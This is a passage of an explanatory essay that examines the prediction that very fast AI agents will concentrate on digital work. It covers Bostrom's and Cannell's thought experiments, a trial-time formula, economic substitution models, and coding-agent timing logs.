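# Why fast AI agents may concentrate on purely digital work

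## What the prediction says and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result, and acting again. Computers can make these decisions much faster than people can, so several writers have concluded that very fast agents will concentrate on work that exists only as data, such as software, finance, cyberattacks, and most information work. They expect physical work to involve too much waiting. The best-known statement of the idea is one paragraph in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the prospect and dangers of machines that outthink people. Jacob Cannell had posted a longer and stranger version three years earlier on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much early discussion of advanced AI.

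### The falling cup

Bostrom imagines a mind just like a human one, except that it runs 10,000 times faster. If a friend drops a teacup, the mind can watch it fall toward the carpet for hours. The friend's face reacts just as slowly, so the mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

A dropped cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, however fast the observer thinks. In that time, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's can do as much thinking as a person does in 4,500 seconds, or an hour and a quarter. Bostrom's figure of "several hours" would require a fall of nearly six metres, but the principle holds. For such a mind, any outside event lasts its real duration multiplied by the speed-up. A person needs at least 150 milliseconds or so to react to anything, which becomes 25 minutes for the fast mind. If a shop delivers a new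 cup the next day, the mind has waited 27 years for it.

A fast mind can work at full speed when it needs nothing from the outside world. Bostrom estimates that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of human time, but the estimate holds only for a thesis that requires no experiments.

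Bostrom concludes from this that a mind of this kind "would prefer to work with digital objects". It could live in virtual reality and earn its living in the information economy. He also offers a second, often forgotten option, which is that the mind could handle matter with extremely small tools. Very roughly, the rate at which an object can swing or vibrate is inversely proportional to its length, so an arm a thousand times shorter can make a thousand times as many movements per second. The economist Robin Hanson applies the same rule in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on an economy of simulated human brains, where a mind running at a thousand times human speed suits a body about a millimetre tall. At Bostrom's speed of 10,000 times human, the body would be under a fifth of a millimetre tall.

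In the book, Bostrom wrote that a fast mind would "prefer" digital work, which is a claim about what it would choose when it could also do physical work. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group that went through the book in 2014, says instead that the fast mind would "cope" with a slow world by being tiny or virtual. This wording loses the claim about choice, because a slow-moving situation might force any agent to cope. It also describes the mind itself as small, whereas Bostrom meant its tools.

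His definition narrows the claim further. The mind in the example can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Given hands, it would be as good at manual work as at digital work, so only its speed can explain why it does little manual work. No existing AI system is so evenly skilled, which makes the prediction hard to test today.

### Inwards, not outwards

The idea that speed matters separately from cleverness predates both writers' work. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of runaway machine intelligence, traces one strand of it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 described what Chalmers calls a "speed explosion". In this scenario, processors double in speed every two years, and machines as capable as people take over designing them. The first doubling after that takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling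 takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

The series converges only if making a chip speeds up along with thinking about it, and a factory still has to etch the silicon. Cannell's 2011 essay emphasizes everything that does not speed up, and it uses a simple estimate for the speed of thought. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, so a brain goes through roughly a thousand ticks for each second of thought. A system with a similar design, built from circuits that tick a billion times a second, would complete a million seconds of thought in each second of real time.

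At a million-fold speedup, a subjective year passes about every thirty seconds, and someone else's five-minute walk seems to last about a decade. Light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of an airliner. Cannell applies the same reasoning to computer networks. Signals take 200 to 300 milliseconds to travel between distant computers, which such a mind would experience as two or three days. A fast data link would seem as slow as an old telephone modem. The mind could not browse the web in any ordinary sense and would have to keep its own copy of most of it nearby. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, suggesting that very fast minds that need to talk often might all move into computers in the same building.

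Even for the people who proposed the prediction, the length of the delay mattered more than whether the work was digital. A web page on another continent is only data, but a mind running a million times faster than a human's would wait what would feel like days for it to load.

Cannell then considers a billion-fold speed-up. Light would travel only 30 centimetres per subjective second (he gives 300, but dividing by a billion gives 30). Even if a new generation of computer chips could somehow be manufactured in eight hours, it would take nearly a million subjective years to arrive. The speed explosion would therefore stall while waiting for new chips, at least from the point of view of the minds inside it.

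His conclusion concerns civilisations more than jobs. An expedition to another star takes resources and an immense wait, and each gain in thinking speed makes the wait longer for the travellers. He expects fast civilisations to put their effort into denser and quicker computing at home, and writes that complexity expands "inwards, not outwards". He offers this as a possible reason why nobody has met aliens. Commenters under the essay quickly replied that a machine with a distant goal could wait, and that a single society willing to expand would outgrow all those that stayed home.

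Bostrom's and Cannell's arguments are thought experiments, not measurements of real machines, and the speeds they chose are round numbers that make the effect vivid. The underlying physics is much firmer. Sandberg (1999), a review of what physics allows very large thinking machines to do, lists limits on density, speed, size, energy and communication that constrain intelligent beings whatever they want. Delay is one of these limits, but how an agent responds to it depends on the agent and whoever pays for it.

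### Loops, waits and verdicts

A *fast agent* is an AI system that makes decisions many times faster than a person would. Its *speed-up*, *s*, is how many times faster it is, which is 10,000 in the teacup story.

Nearly all work proceeds in *feedback loops*. One loop consists of acting, seeing the result and deciding what to do next, as when a cook salts the soup, tastes it and considers whether to add more. A fast agent shortens the thinking part of the loop. The *outside wait*, written *L*, is the part that faster thinking cannot shorten. For a programmer it may be the time a computer takes to run a test, and for a biologist it may be the days that cells take to grow.

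Attempts are *serial trials* when each depends on the result of the one before. A baker who adjusts a recipe from loaf to loaf is making serial trials, and extra ovens help only a little, because the baker does not know what to change in the fourth loaf until the third has come out. Bostrom thought that raw speed has its special advantage over a large crowd of ordinary minds in long chains of steps that cannot be done in parallel. But a fast agent's waits on the outside world also add up in those chains.

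The *verdict* is the signal that shows whether an attempt worked. People easily confuse it with the action taking effect. A job application sent by email reaches the employer's inbox within seconds, but the answer may take three weeks, and an applicant who hopes to learn how to write better applications has to wait for it. Verdicts can also be unclear. A rejection without reasons gives the applicant little idea which paragraph to change.

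A *digital domain* is work that is done entirely on computers and produces only data, such as sorting a folder of photographs by date. A *physical domain* is work that requires moving, changing or measuring matter, such as putting up a shelf.

These definitions separate whether work is digital from whether its feedback is fast and informative, a distinction the prediction tends to blur. The job application is digital, but its result comes slowly and tells the applicant little. Throwing a dart is physical, and the thrower knows within a second exactly how far off it was.

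### Choice, deployment and training

If most fast agents in some future year worked on software and very few on plumbing, the prediction would have come true. That could happen in three different ways, and we would need different evidence for each.

The first is *choice*, meaning that agents prefer digital work. An agent with a broad goal and some freedom over how to reach it picks the digital route because it gets more done there for each hour of waiting. This is Bostrom's version. To test it, a researcher would have to offer agents tasks that are equally rewarding and that they perform equally well, and vary only how long they must wait on the outside world. Even a clear preference for the quick tasks would be weak evidence, since an agent might have picked it up from its training text. Stronger evidence would be the same agent preferring quick tasks more when it runs at a higher speed.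 Records of what long-running agents do with open-ended instructions and their own budget would also help. An agent that writes software because a customer asked for it is not evidence of choice.

*Deployment* means that the owners of agents put them there. Hanson described something close to this in Gizmodo's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, which discussed "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He expected some ems to clean and assemble things in robot bodies, but most to do desk jobs "like engineering or finance" in virtual offices. Hardware that runs an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, so whoever pays for it matches the speed to the task. He did not suppose that ems would avoid the physical world because it is slow. An em managing a tiny, quick factory has to be fast, but one in charge of a supertanker can run slowly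 on cheaper hardware.

On Hanson's account, the prediction applies to fast agents rather than to all agents. If speed costs money, nobody would buy a mind running at 10,000 times human speed to steer a ship, but an artificial captain running at ordinary speed could still do the job. Fast agents would then concentrate in fast-moving work, while agents in general would be used everywhere. Budgets, prices and usage records can show what firms buy agents to do and whether they pay extra for speed in some lines of work but not others. These records may also reflect decisions unrelated to speed. For example, a firm may keep an agent away from machinery because an accident would be expensive or because it owns no robots.

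The third is *training*. Agents learn digital work faster. Much of the training of current systems is practice by trial and error, in which the system makes an attempt, receives a verdict, and is adjusted accordingly. Where attempts cost little and verdicts are quick and clear, a system can fit a great deal of practice into a day. This could produce many agents that program well and fold laundry badly, even if nobody prefers digital work. One can test this by comparing how much a system improves per day and per dollar of practice across domains that differ in outside wait and in the quality of the verdict. Here too a rival explanation needs ruling out. Moravec's paradox, the old observation that much of what people find hard is easy for machines and the reverse, would lead us to expect clumsy robots even if every robot could practise as quickly as a program.

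The three causes reinforce one another. Systems that respond well to training on code become worth buying for coding, their buyers provide money and data for more of that training, and an agent with any choice over its work would have good reason to stick to what it does best. Once this is happening, a count of agents by occupation could not separate the causes, but the order in which things happened might.

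Bostrom wrote about what a fast mind would choose to do, and Cannell wrote about what fast civilisations would find worthwhile, which is much the same question. The evidence about present systems mostly concerns training and deployment, because people assign today's agents most of their tasks and decide what they practise. A finding that current systems are better at writing code than at handling objects is therefore consistent with Bostrom's prediction but does not test it, since the mind he described could be equally good at both and still choose digital work.

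### Which cases can tell the explanations apart

Software is the obvious place to look, but taken alone it is one of the least informative, because it is digital and a programmer can also often test it within seconds. If agents do well there, either property could be the reason. Discussions of the subject often blur the two. On a personal blog, Yi Hein (2026) expects thinking at extreme speed to transform mathematics first, then physics, then biology, because theoretical fields are the easiest to move onto computers. That may well be the right order. But mathematics also has an unusual way to check results, since a computer can verify a proof written out in full formal detail, and the ranking would be the same whichever property explained it.

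Digital work can involve fast actions and still depend on slower processes. Trading in financial markets is wholly digital, and an order goes through in microseconds, but it may take years to establish whether a strategy was any good. Much office work has a similar but shorter delay, because a program can edit a report instantly but a person then has to read it and decide whether it is good enough. In an attack on a computer network, the attempts are quick, while the defenders make repairs at human speed. Sandberg (2018) calls such mismatches between the pace of computation and the pace of control "cybernetic gaps".

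Walking, flying and driving are physical tasks, but a robot's controller can practise them in a simulator, a program that imitates physical events, without waiting for a real machine to make each mistake. Handling objects with robot hands is harder to simulate well. Laboratory work involves long waits that no one has found a way to skip. An agent could also hire a person to do the parts that need hands.

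If digital work as such attracts or suits fast agents, then trading and office work should resemble software, and robot walking should resemble laboratory work. If quick, clear feedback on results matters instead, robot walking should resemble software, and some fully digital professions should not.

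## The timing argument and its objections

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with a grocery trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the danger of superhuman AI. The trip takes three hours, with two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour of picking out items. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, two-fifths of the original time. Even with instant travel, it would take an hour.

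### Time per trial

Let *C* be the time a person spends thinking during one trial. An agent with speed-up *s* does the same thinking in *C/s* and then waits *L* for the outside world:

time per trial = *C/s* + *L*

A person takes *C* + *L* per trial and the agent takes *C/s* + *L*, so the agent gets through serial trials (*C* + *L*) / (*C/s* + *L*) times as fast. As *s* grows, *C/s* approaches zero and the ratio approaches a ceiling of 1 + *C/L*. Amdahl's law in computer science uses the same arithmetic to show how far extra processors can speed up a calculation when some of its steps must follow one another.

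The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements. A wet lab is a laboratory that works with living cells and liquid chemicals.

| Trial | *C* | *L* | Person's time | Time at *s* = 100 | Gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | 10 min | 30 s | 10 min 30 s | 36 s | 17.5 | 21 |
| Robot trial | 10 min | 2 min | 12 min | 2 min 6 s | 5.7 | 6 |
| Wet-lab experiment | 1 h | 48 h | 49 h | 48 h 36 s | 1.02 | 1.02 |

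In the wet lab, a person who never slept could run about 179 experiments a year if each depended on the one before, while an agent thinking a hundred times faster could run 182.

The gains from extra speed also shrink quickly. An agent reaches half its ceiling when *s* equals *C/L*, which is a speed-up of 20 for the software change and 5 for the robot trial. Raising the speed-up from 100 to 10,000 would make the software trials about 20% faster and the robot trials about 5% faster.

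The agent is faster than the person at all three kinds of work, so the formula gives no reason to expect a fast agent to be bad at physical work. But the agent gives up more digital work to do it. In the time each needs for one robot trial, the person could make 1.14 software changes and the agent 3.5. In the time each needs for one wet-lab experiment, the person could make 280 software changes and the agent about 4,800. Economists say that a producer has a *comparative advantage* in work for which it gives up less other work than another producer would. On these figures, the agent has a comparative advantage in software and the person has one in laboratory work, although the agent is faster at both. If the two can trade, they produce more in total when the agent writes software and the person runs the experiments. In this form, Bostrom's claim about what a fast mind would prefer becomes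 a claim about where its time is most valuable.

In the formula, trials with a higher ratio of thinking to waiting, *C/L*, gain more from speed, whether or not the work is digital. A robot trial with a 30-second wait would gain as much as the software change. An emailed job application that takes an hour to write and three weeks to get an answer gains 0.2%, less than the cell culture does.

### Slow arms and dim light

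In physical work, some of the time an agent spends waiting on the outside world comes from the size of the equipment and the speed of signals. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* explains why acting and sensing both get harder for a machine as its processor gets faster.

A controller acts by sending a command to an actuator, a part that moves something, such as a motor or an arm. If the actuator has size *d* and signals travel at speed *v*, the command and the reply together take 2*d/v* seconds. Sandberg measures this wait in processor cycles. A processor of frequency *f* completes *f* cycles each second, so the wait should be 2*df/v* cycles. The printed formula divides by *f* instead, which looks like a mistake. The units are wrong, and by that formula a faster processor would wait fewer cycles, contradicting Sandberg's point that the world is sluggish for fast controllers.

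His fuller formula, which needs the same correction, includes the time the actuator takes to respond. Many physical systems have response times proportional to their size. If that time is *K* seconds per metre, the wait in cycles is (2/*v* + *K*) × *d* × *f*. Suppose a one-metre robot arm takes half a second to respond, its signals travel at 200,000 kilometres per second, and its processor runs at three billion cycles per second. The signals account for 30 cycles of waiting and the arm's movement for 1.5 billion. Moving the computer closer to the arm would therefore save at most 30 cycles, while making the arm a thousand times smaller would cut the wait a thousandfold.

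Faster sensing is noisier because only a limited amount of light and sound reaches a sensor each second. A sensor that takes *f* readings per second from a source of intensity *I* collects *I/f* units of energy per reading. Suppose a million photons reach a camera pixel every second. At 100 readings per second, each reading catches about 10,000 photons, with a random variation of about 1%. At a million readings per second, each catches one photon on average, and the variation is as large as the signal. Faster reasoning cannot make up for this, because the information has not yet arrived. Sandberg suggests that the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty the decider will accept.

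He concludes that fast computation helps small systems in intense surroundings more than large systems that depend on weak, uncertain signals. This is not the same as the division between digital and physical work, because a tiny machine under a bright light is physical and still suits a fast controller.

Speed also helps directly in some physical work that the trial formula does not describe. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire, several times less than a person needs to react. Quicker reactions also keep a helmsman from oversteering and making the boat sway from side to side. Sandberg calls the change from unstable to stable control a "cybernetic feedback shift". But the gain tends to come all at once. Dedicated electronics could already make the airbag decision in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made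 it more sophisticated. Speed can therefore be valuable in physical control until the agent keeps pace with the machine, but it adds much less after that.

### Waiting need not occupy the agent

Some readers told Cannell that a machine could simply wait, and thought he had treated a fast mind as if it were an impatient person. One pointed out that a machine too impatient to deal with slow processes would be of little use to its owners.

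The disagreement is about whether an agent's *discount rate*, the rate at which a result loses value to it with delay, applies to the time the agent experiences or to calendar time. At 10,000 times human speed, an agent experiences a 48-hour experiment as 55 years. If it discounts by 3% for each year it experiences, the result is worth only about a fifth of its full value when it arrives, whereas discounting by 3% for each calendar year reduces the value by less than 0.02%. Cannell's argument that fast minds would be reluctant to travel depends on the first kind of discounting. Another reader replied that a mind's discount rate should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can usefully plan, and that thinking quickly shortens neither. An agent built to serve people would presumably discount by calendar time, as they do.

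An agent can also work on other trials while it waits. To keep thinking without a pause, it needs 1 + *sL/C* trials running side by side. At *s* = 100 that means 6 software changes, 21 robots or about 4,800 wet-lab experiments. It then completes a trial every *C/s* and loses no thinking time to waiting. A wet-lab experiment takes up only its hour of thinking, which the agent does in 36 seconds. The agent could have thought through six software changes in that time, but a person could also think through six in an hour, so the agent no longer has a comparative advantage in software.

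But running trials side by side works only if they don't depend on each other. If each of 20 two-day experiments uses the result of the one before, the series will take 40 days, no matter how fast the agent is or how many incubators it has. The agent is free to do other work during the waits, but they still limit how quickly it can finish the series. The side-by-side trials also need 21 robots or thousands of culture dishes, and where equipment is scarce, its owner may still prefer to give the agent other work.

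Faster thinking makes switching between tasks more attractive. In a note to his 2018 paper, Sandberg models an agent that can try several tasks briefly and then stay with the best. The benefit of finding a better task grows with the thinking time left to spend on it, while each switch carries a fixed penalty. The argument holds if the penalty is small, the agent can judge a task quickly and there are not too many tasks to consider.

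Another option is to slow the agent down. Hanson estimates in *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that doubling an em's speed would double its cost up to perhaps a million times human speed. A given piece of thinking would then cost the same at any speed in that range, because the faster mind finishes proportionally sooner. The extra expense would come only from running the agent while it waits. An agent that ran at 100 times human speed throughout a 48-hour experiment would use as much computing as 4,800 hours of human-speed thought to do one hour of useful thinking. Anyone paying for it would pause the agent or lend its computers to other work. Pausing still costs something, because the agent's memory must be stored. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving a mind's speed roughly halves its cost until memory becomes the main expense, after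 which slowing down saves little.

Hanson matches a mind's speed to its body because the small moving parts of a human body swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and the brain reacts on about that timescale. Faster reactions would sometimes help, but not enough to justify the extra resources. The millimetre-tall bodies in *The Age of Em* follow from the same reasoning, though a comment on Overcoming Bias adds the condition that the mind must want natural control of its body. Shrinking the body shortens only the part of the wait for the outside world that comes from moving limbs. A millimetre-tall laboratory assistant could pick up its tools very quickly, but the cells it was growing would divide no sooner.

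Conversation also calls for matched speeds. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an exchange, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with each other rather than with people. Hanson instead expects emulated minds that often talk to people to run at nearly human speed, which would let them stay involved in human affairs.

The inward turn that Cannell describes would still partly occur if minds could adjust their speeds. Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that transport across a city would seem very slow to minds running at a thousand times human speed, which would encourage very local production and strongly discourage space travel. This prediction concerns minds whose owners chose a high speed because it was profitable, and it does not assume that the minds cannot wait.

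### Thinking instead of testing

A project that needs *N* serial trials takes *N* × (*C/s* + *L*), and being able to wait does not shorten this. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a good enough reasoner can reduce *N* and *L*. In their *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they concede that a civilisation running a thousand times faster would not invent things a thousand times faster, but they expect the need for experiments to hold it back much less than the grocery trip suggests.

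An agent can sometimes wait less for results by thinking more. It may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is equally reliable. It can run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or put several questions into a single experiment and work out the separate answers afterwards. It can build equipment that gets results sooner. Sometimes it can skip the test by designing something that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is correct.

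A faster agent can do all of these in less time. Suppose an agent at *s* = 100 does 4,800 person-hours of thinking before each 48-hour experiment. The thinking takes the agent 48 hours, which doubles the length of each round, but it saves time overall if it more than halves the number of rounds. The same thinking would take one person more than two years, too long for a human scientist to spend preparing for every experiment.

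The supplement describes a similar contrast in human engineering. Software engineers experiment constantly and fix whatever breaks, because each trial takes almost no time or money. Engineers who build space probes cannot do that, so they design carefully before launch, fit in as many experiments as they can and give the probe general equipment that they can direct from Earth later. A fast agent doing slow physical work would have good reason to behave like the engineers who build space probes.

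The supplement's historical evidence is weaker than the general argument. The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The researchers removed bottlenecks as they went and did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better machines and methods. The project finished $300 million under budget but only two years early, which is 13% less time than planned.

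The most striking example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, by photographing stars during the solar eclipse of 1919, and that careful thinkers did not need to wait because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight-year figure is questionable. Einstein completed the theory in late 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. Counting from 1911 gives eight years, but his prediction that year for how far the Sun bends starlight was only half the correct figure. He corrected it by further thought before anyone had measured the effect, which supports the argument. On the other hand, thought could replace a new observation because astronomers had already spent generations recording Mercury's position.

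In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists several limits they would still face. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and scientific experiments often have to follow one another, so a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten. Some questions lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a larger accelerator sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails. Human constraints, such as the legal requirements for medical trials, also add delays.

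Amodei thinks laboratory science could speed up by much more than 2%. He expects these limits to hold intelligence back at first, but expects it to get around many of them over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace tests on live animals. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come ten times as often, or more, with many more talented researchers. This is compatible with the 1.02 in the table, which assumes the same chain of experiments, each taking 48 hours. Amodei believes that many of the big discoveries do not depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them at the same time, and that some came late for lack of an idea. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes, a delay that faster incubators would not have shortened.

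A reply on LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, disputes that anyone could be confident there is no way to speed up or get around the limits Amodei thinks will remain. This shifts the burden of proof without showing how any particular limit would be overcome. Both sides accept that intelligence can shorten a slow project, but they disagree about how close current practice already is to the shortest possible time. A general argument cannot settle that, because the answer differs between a cell culture, a particle accelerator and a medical trial.

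The objection that thinking can replace experiments is hard to use as an argument that fast agents will spread into physical work, because that thinking is itself digital. A fast agent that designed a drug with five experiments instead of fifty would solve a physical problem but spend almost all its working hours on a computer.

### Scarcity pulls agents back

If fast agents make digital work abundant, buyers will pay less for it, while the physical work that goes with it becomes relatively scarce and expensive. This could draw effort back to physical work. How strongly it does so depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another. When digital output becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical output, the quantity buyers want rises by *σ*% relative to physical output. Two goods are complements if *σ* is below 1, as with building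 plans and builders, and substitutes if it is above 1, as is sometimes the case with video calls and business trips.

Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides work out the result for an economy with many sectors in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (2007). Three steps give the version for two sectors. Suppose that productivity in digital work has risen *A* times as much as in physical work. If labour can move freely between the two, the relative price of digital output falls to 1/*A*. Buyers respond by wanting *A* to the power *σ* times as much of it, relative to physical output. But each unit now takes only 1/*A* as much labour, so the labour in digital work, relative to physical work, changes by

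*A*^(*σ* − 1)

At a speed-up of 100, the software change sped up by a factor of 17.5 and the wet-lab experiment by 1.02, a ratio of about 17. Suppose labour is split equally between digital and physical work at first. If *σ* is 0.5, buyers want about four times as much digital output, but digital workers are 17 times as productive, so digital work needs only a quarter as much labour as physical work, and its share of labour falls to about 20%. If *σ* is 2, buyers want 289 times as much digital output, and the share rises to about 94%. If *σ* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the split stays equal. The same gain in speed can therefore move labour into or out of digital work, depending on what people want to buy.

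Historical evidence suggests that *σ* is low between broad categories of goods. Ngai and Pissarides show that with *σ* below 1, workers move to the sectors where productivity improves most slowly. This confirms a claim that the economist William Baumol made in 1967, and it fits the long movement of workers out of farming and later into services. Real consumption of services relative to goods has also changed much less than the share of spending on them, which points to a low *σ*. But these figures compare farming, manufacturing and services, which each contain both digital and physical work, so they do not measure *σ* between writing software and running a laboratory.

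In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to the tasks inside a business and call hard-to-replace tasks "weak links". When *σ* is below 1, a firm with infinite output of every task but one would have a total output no larger than its output of the remaining task. They cite another economist's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which again is not the elasticity between digital and physical tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

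They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any further tasks. Most of the gain came from moving machines into new work, not from improving them at the work they already did. If that pattern continues, owners of fast agents have more to gain by extending them into slow work than by making them faster at software. The numbers are preliminary, and the authors used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call heroic.

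The pull toward scarce work depends on agents being able to do it. Ngai and Pissarides assume that labour moves freely, but an agent with no hands cannot take a job on a building site when wages there rise. People and money would go there instead, with some of the money spent on robots. Amodei expects people to keep a relative advantage in the physical world, and perhaps an absolute one, for a significant time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an illustrative calculation in which computing power grows by about 22% a year and machines take over cognitive work after about 11 years, but physical work only after about 92. Between those dates, about half of all income still goes to human workers. The gap of about 80 years follows from the calculation's assumptions, which at that growth rate imply that physical work needs roughly ten million times as much computing as cognitive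 work.

Even when agents can do both digital and physical work, comparative advantage affects who moves to physical work first. If digital work comes to need less labour, people and slower agents would gain the most from moving because they would give up the least software output, and the fastest agents would move last.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they collect data from it. When tasks are complements, investment tends to go to those with little data, because they hold back the rest. When tasks are mild substitutes, investment can go to those that already have the most data, which generates more data and attracts more investment. This second case resembles the training route into digital work, except that buyers' demand starts the process.

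Economists and AI researchers disagree sharply about how long weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of their disagreement about growth to this question. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. The timing affects where agents work because scarcity draws them to physical work only while that work remains scarce.

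The value of *σ* also depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that thought can replace most experiments. If they are, digital work is a good substitute for physical work, *σ* is high, and agents crowd into digital work. Otherwise the two kinds of work are complements, and the scarcity of physical work pulls effort back towards the laboratory.

### When the argument holds

The timing argument gives a fast agent a reason to concentrate on one kind of work if two conditions hold. First, thinking must take up a larger share of each trial in that work than in other work, counting the wait for the result as part of the trial if the next attempt depends on it. Second, the slower work must consist of long chains of dependent trials, or the agent or some costly equipment must stand idle between trials. An agent that can pause with little loss and has thousands of independent experiments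 to run has no such reason.

The argument has two more conditions. First, extra thought must not reduce the number of slow trials so much that the physical project also becomes quick, though even then most of the agent's work would be digital. Second, buyers must want enough of the output to keep the agents busy as it gets cheaper. This is certain only if *σ* is above 1 or the agents cannot do the physical work at all. If *σ* is 0.5 and the agents can do both kinds of work, the best-paid use of a fast agent's next hour may be planning experiments for a slow laboratory.

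## Software and mathematics: work a computer can check

The timing argument favours work where thinking takes up most of each trial. Programming looks like the clearest case, and people have used AI agents for it long enough to log how the agents spend their time.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that a calendar program gives February 2028 only 28 days. The agent consists of a language model, which writes text, and a *harness*, an ordinary program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fixes such a bug. Codex searches the project for relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs tests, which can take dozens of exchanges between the harness and the model.

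In the calendar example, the model requests a search for "February", opens one of the files found and rewrites a line that ignored leap years. The compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute, stops at line 40 because a bracket is missing. The model adds the bracket and the code compiles. The harness then runs the tests, short programs that compare the code's answers with answers a programmer wrote down in advance. One test prints "expected 29, got 28" because the model corrected one function but overlooked another. The model edits the second function, every test passes, and the agent tells the user that the calendar works.

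After each edit, an agent can compile the code or run tests and see within seconds which line is faulty or which number is wrong. This is far more than the job applicant learns from a rejection without reasons. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the model's input grows with the conversation, so earlier results remain available to it, up to a limit called the context window.

### Where the time goes

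For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Codex or Claude Code between September 2025 and June 2026. On an average request, the agent called the model about nine times, made about eleven tool calls (such as searches, edits and test runs) and took 4.3 minutes.

The table divides up that time and applies the earlier formula for the ceiling, 1 + *C/L*, where *C* is the time the model now spends writing and *L* is everything else. The last column shows how many times faster the work would go if the model wrote instantly.

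| Stretch of work | Model writing | Tools running | Waiting for the person | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 41.0% | 59.8% | none | 1.7 |
| Whole session, counting no pause beyond an hour | 14.5% | 21.2% | 64.3% | 1.2 |
| Whole session | 3.3% | 4.8% | 92.3% | 1.03 |

Some rows add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because tools sometimes run while the model is writing. The ceilings are far below the 21 calculated earlier for a software change because they are measured against an agent that already thinks quickly, while the earlier figure was measured against a person who thinks for ten minutes per change.

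Tool time was concentrated in a few long calls. Half of all requests involved 0.3 seconds of tool time or less, while calls lasting more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls and 85% of total tool time. If the agent's thinking were instant, a typical request would therefore finish almost at once, but the rare long one would take about as long as before. Tool time is also an imperfect measure of how long the agent waits for something outside itself, because one tool starts a second copy of the agent, which spends its time thinking, and another asks the user a question. The logs come from the developers' own research on computer systems, which probably involves more long experiments than most programming.

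Other measurements vary widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share of run time at 71% to 98% on a set of standard tests. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) attributes 13% to 48% of run time to tools, depending on the tasks and the harness. *AgentCgroup* (2026) puts the model's share at only 40% to 45%, partly because it counts the time spent setting up a fresh environment for each task, which was 31% to 48% of the total. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that everything other than the main model took most of the time across ten applications, and that an agent doing research could run for hours.

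Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted and how long its tasks were. Even within *AgentCgroup*, tools took from 0% to 86% of a task's time, excluding setup. Running tests took 73% of the time agents spent on typed commands with one model and 45% with another, so agents in these tasks often waited longest for test results.

### Faster text and what it exposes

Language models write in *tokens*, which average roughly three-quarters of an English word. In the TraceLab logs, the median speed, including the delay before the first token, was 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras, the chip company whose hardware runs the service, says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6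 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) that Ultrafast mode runs at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

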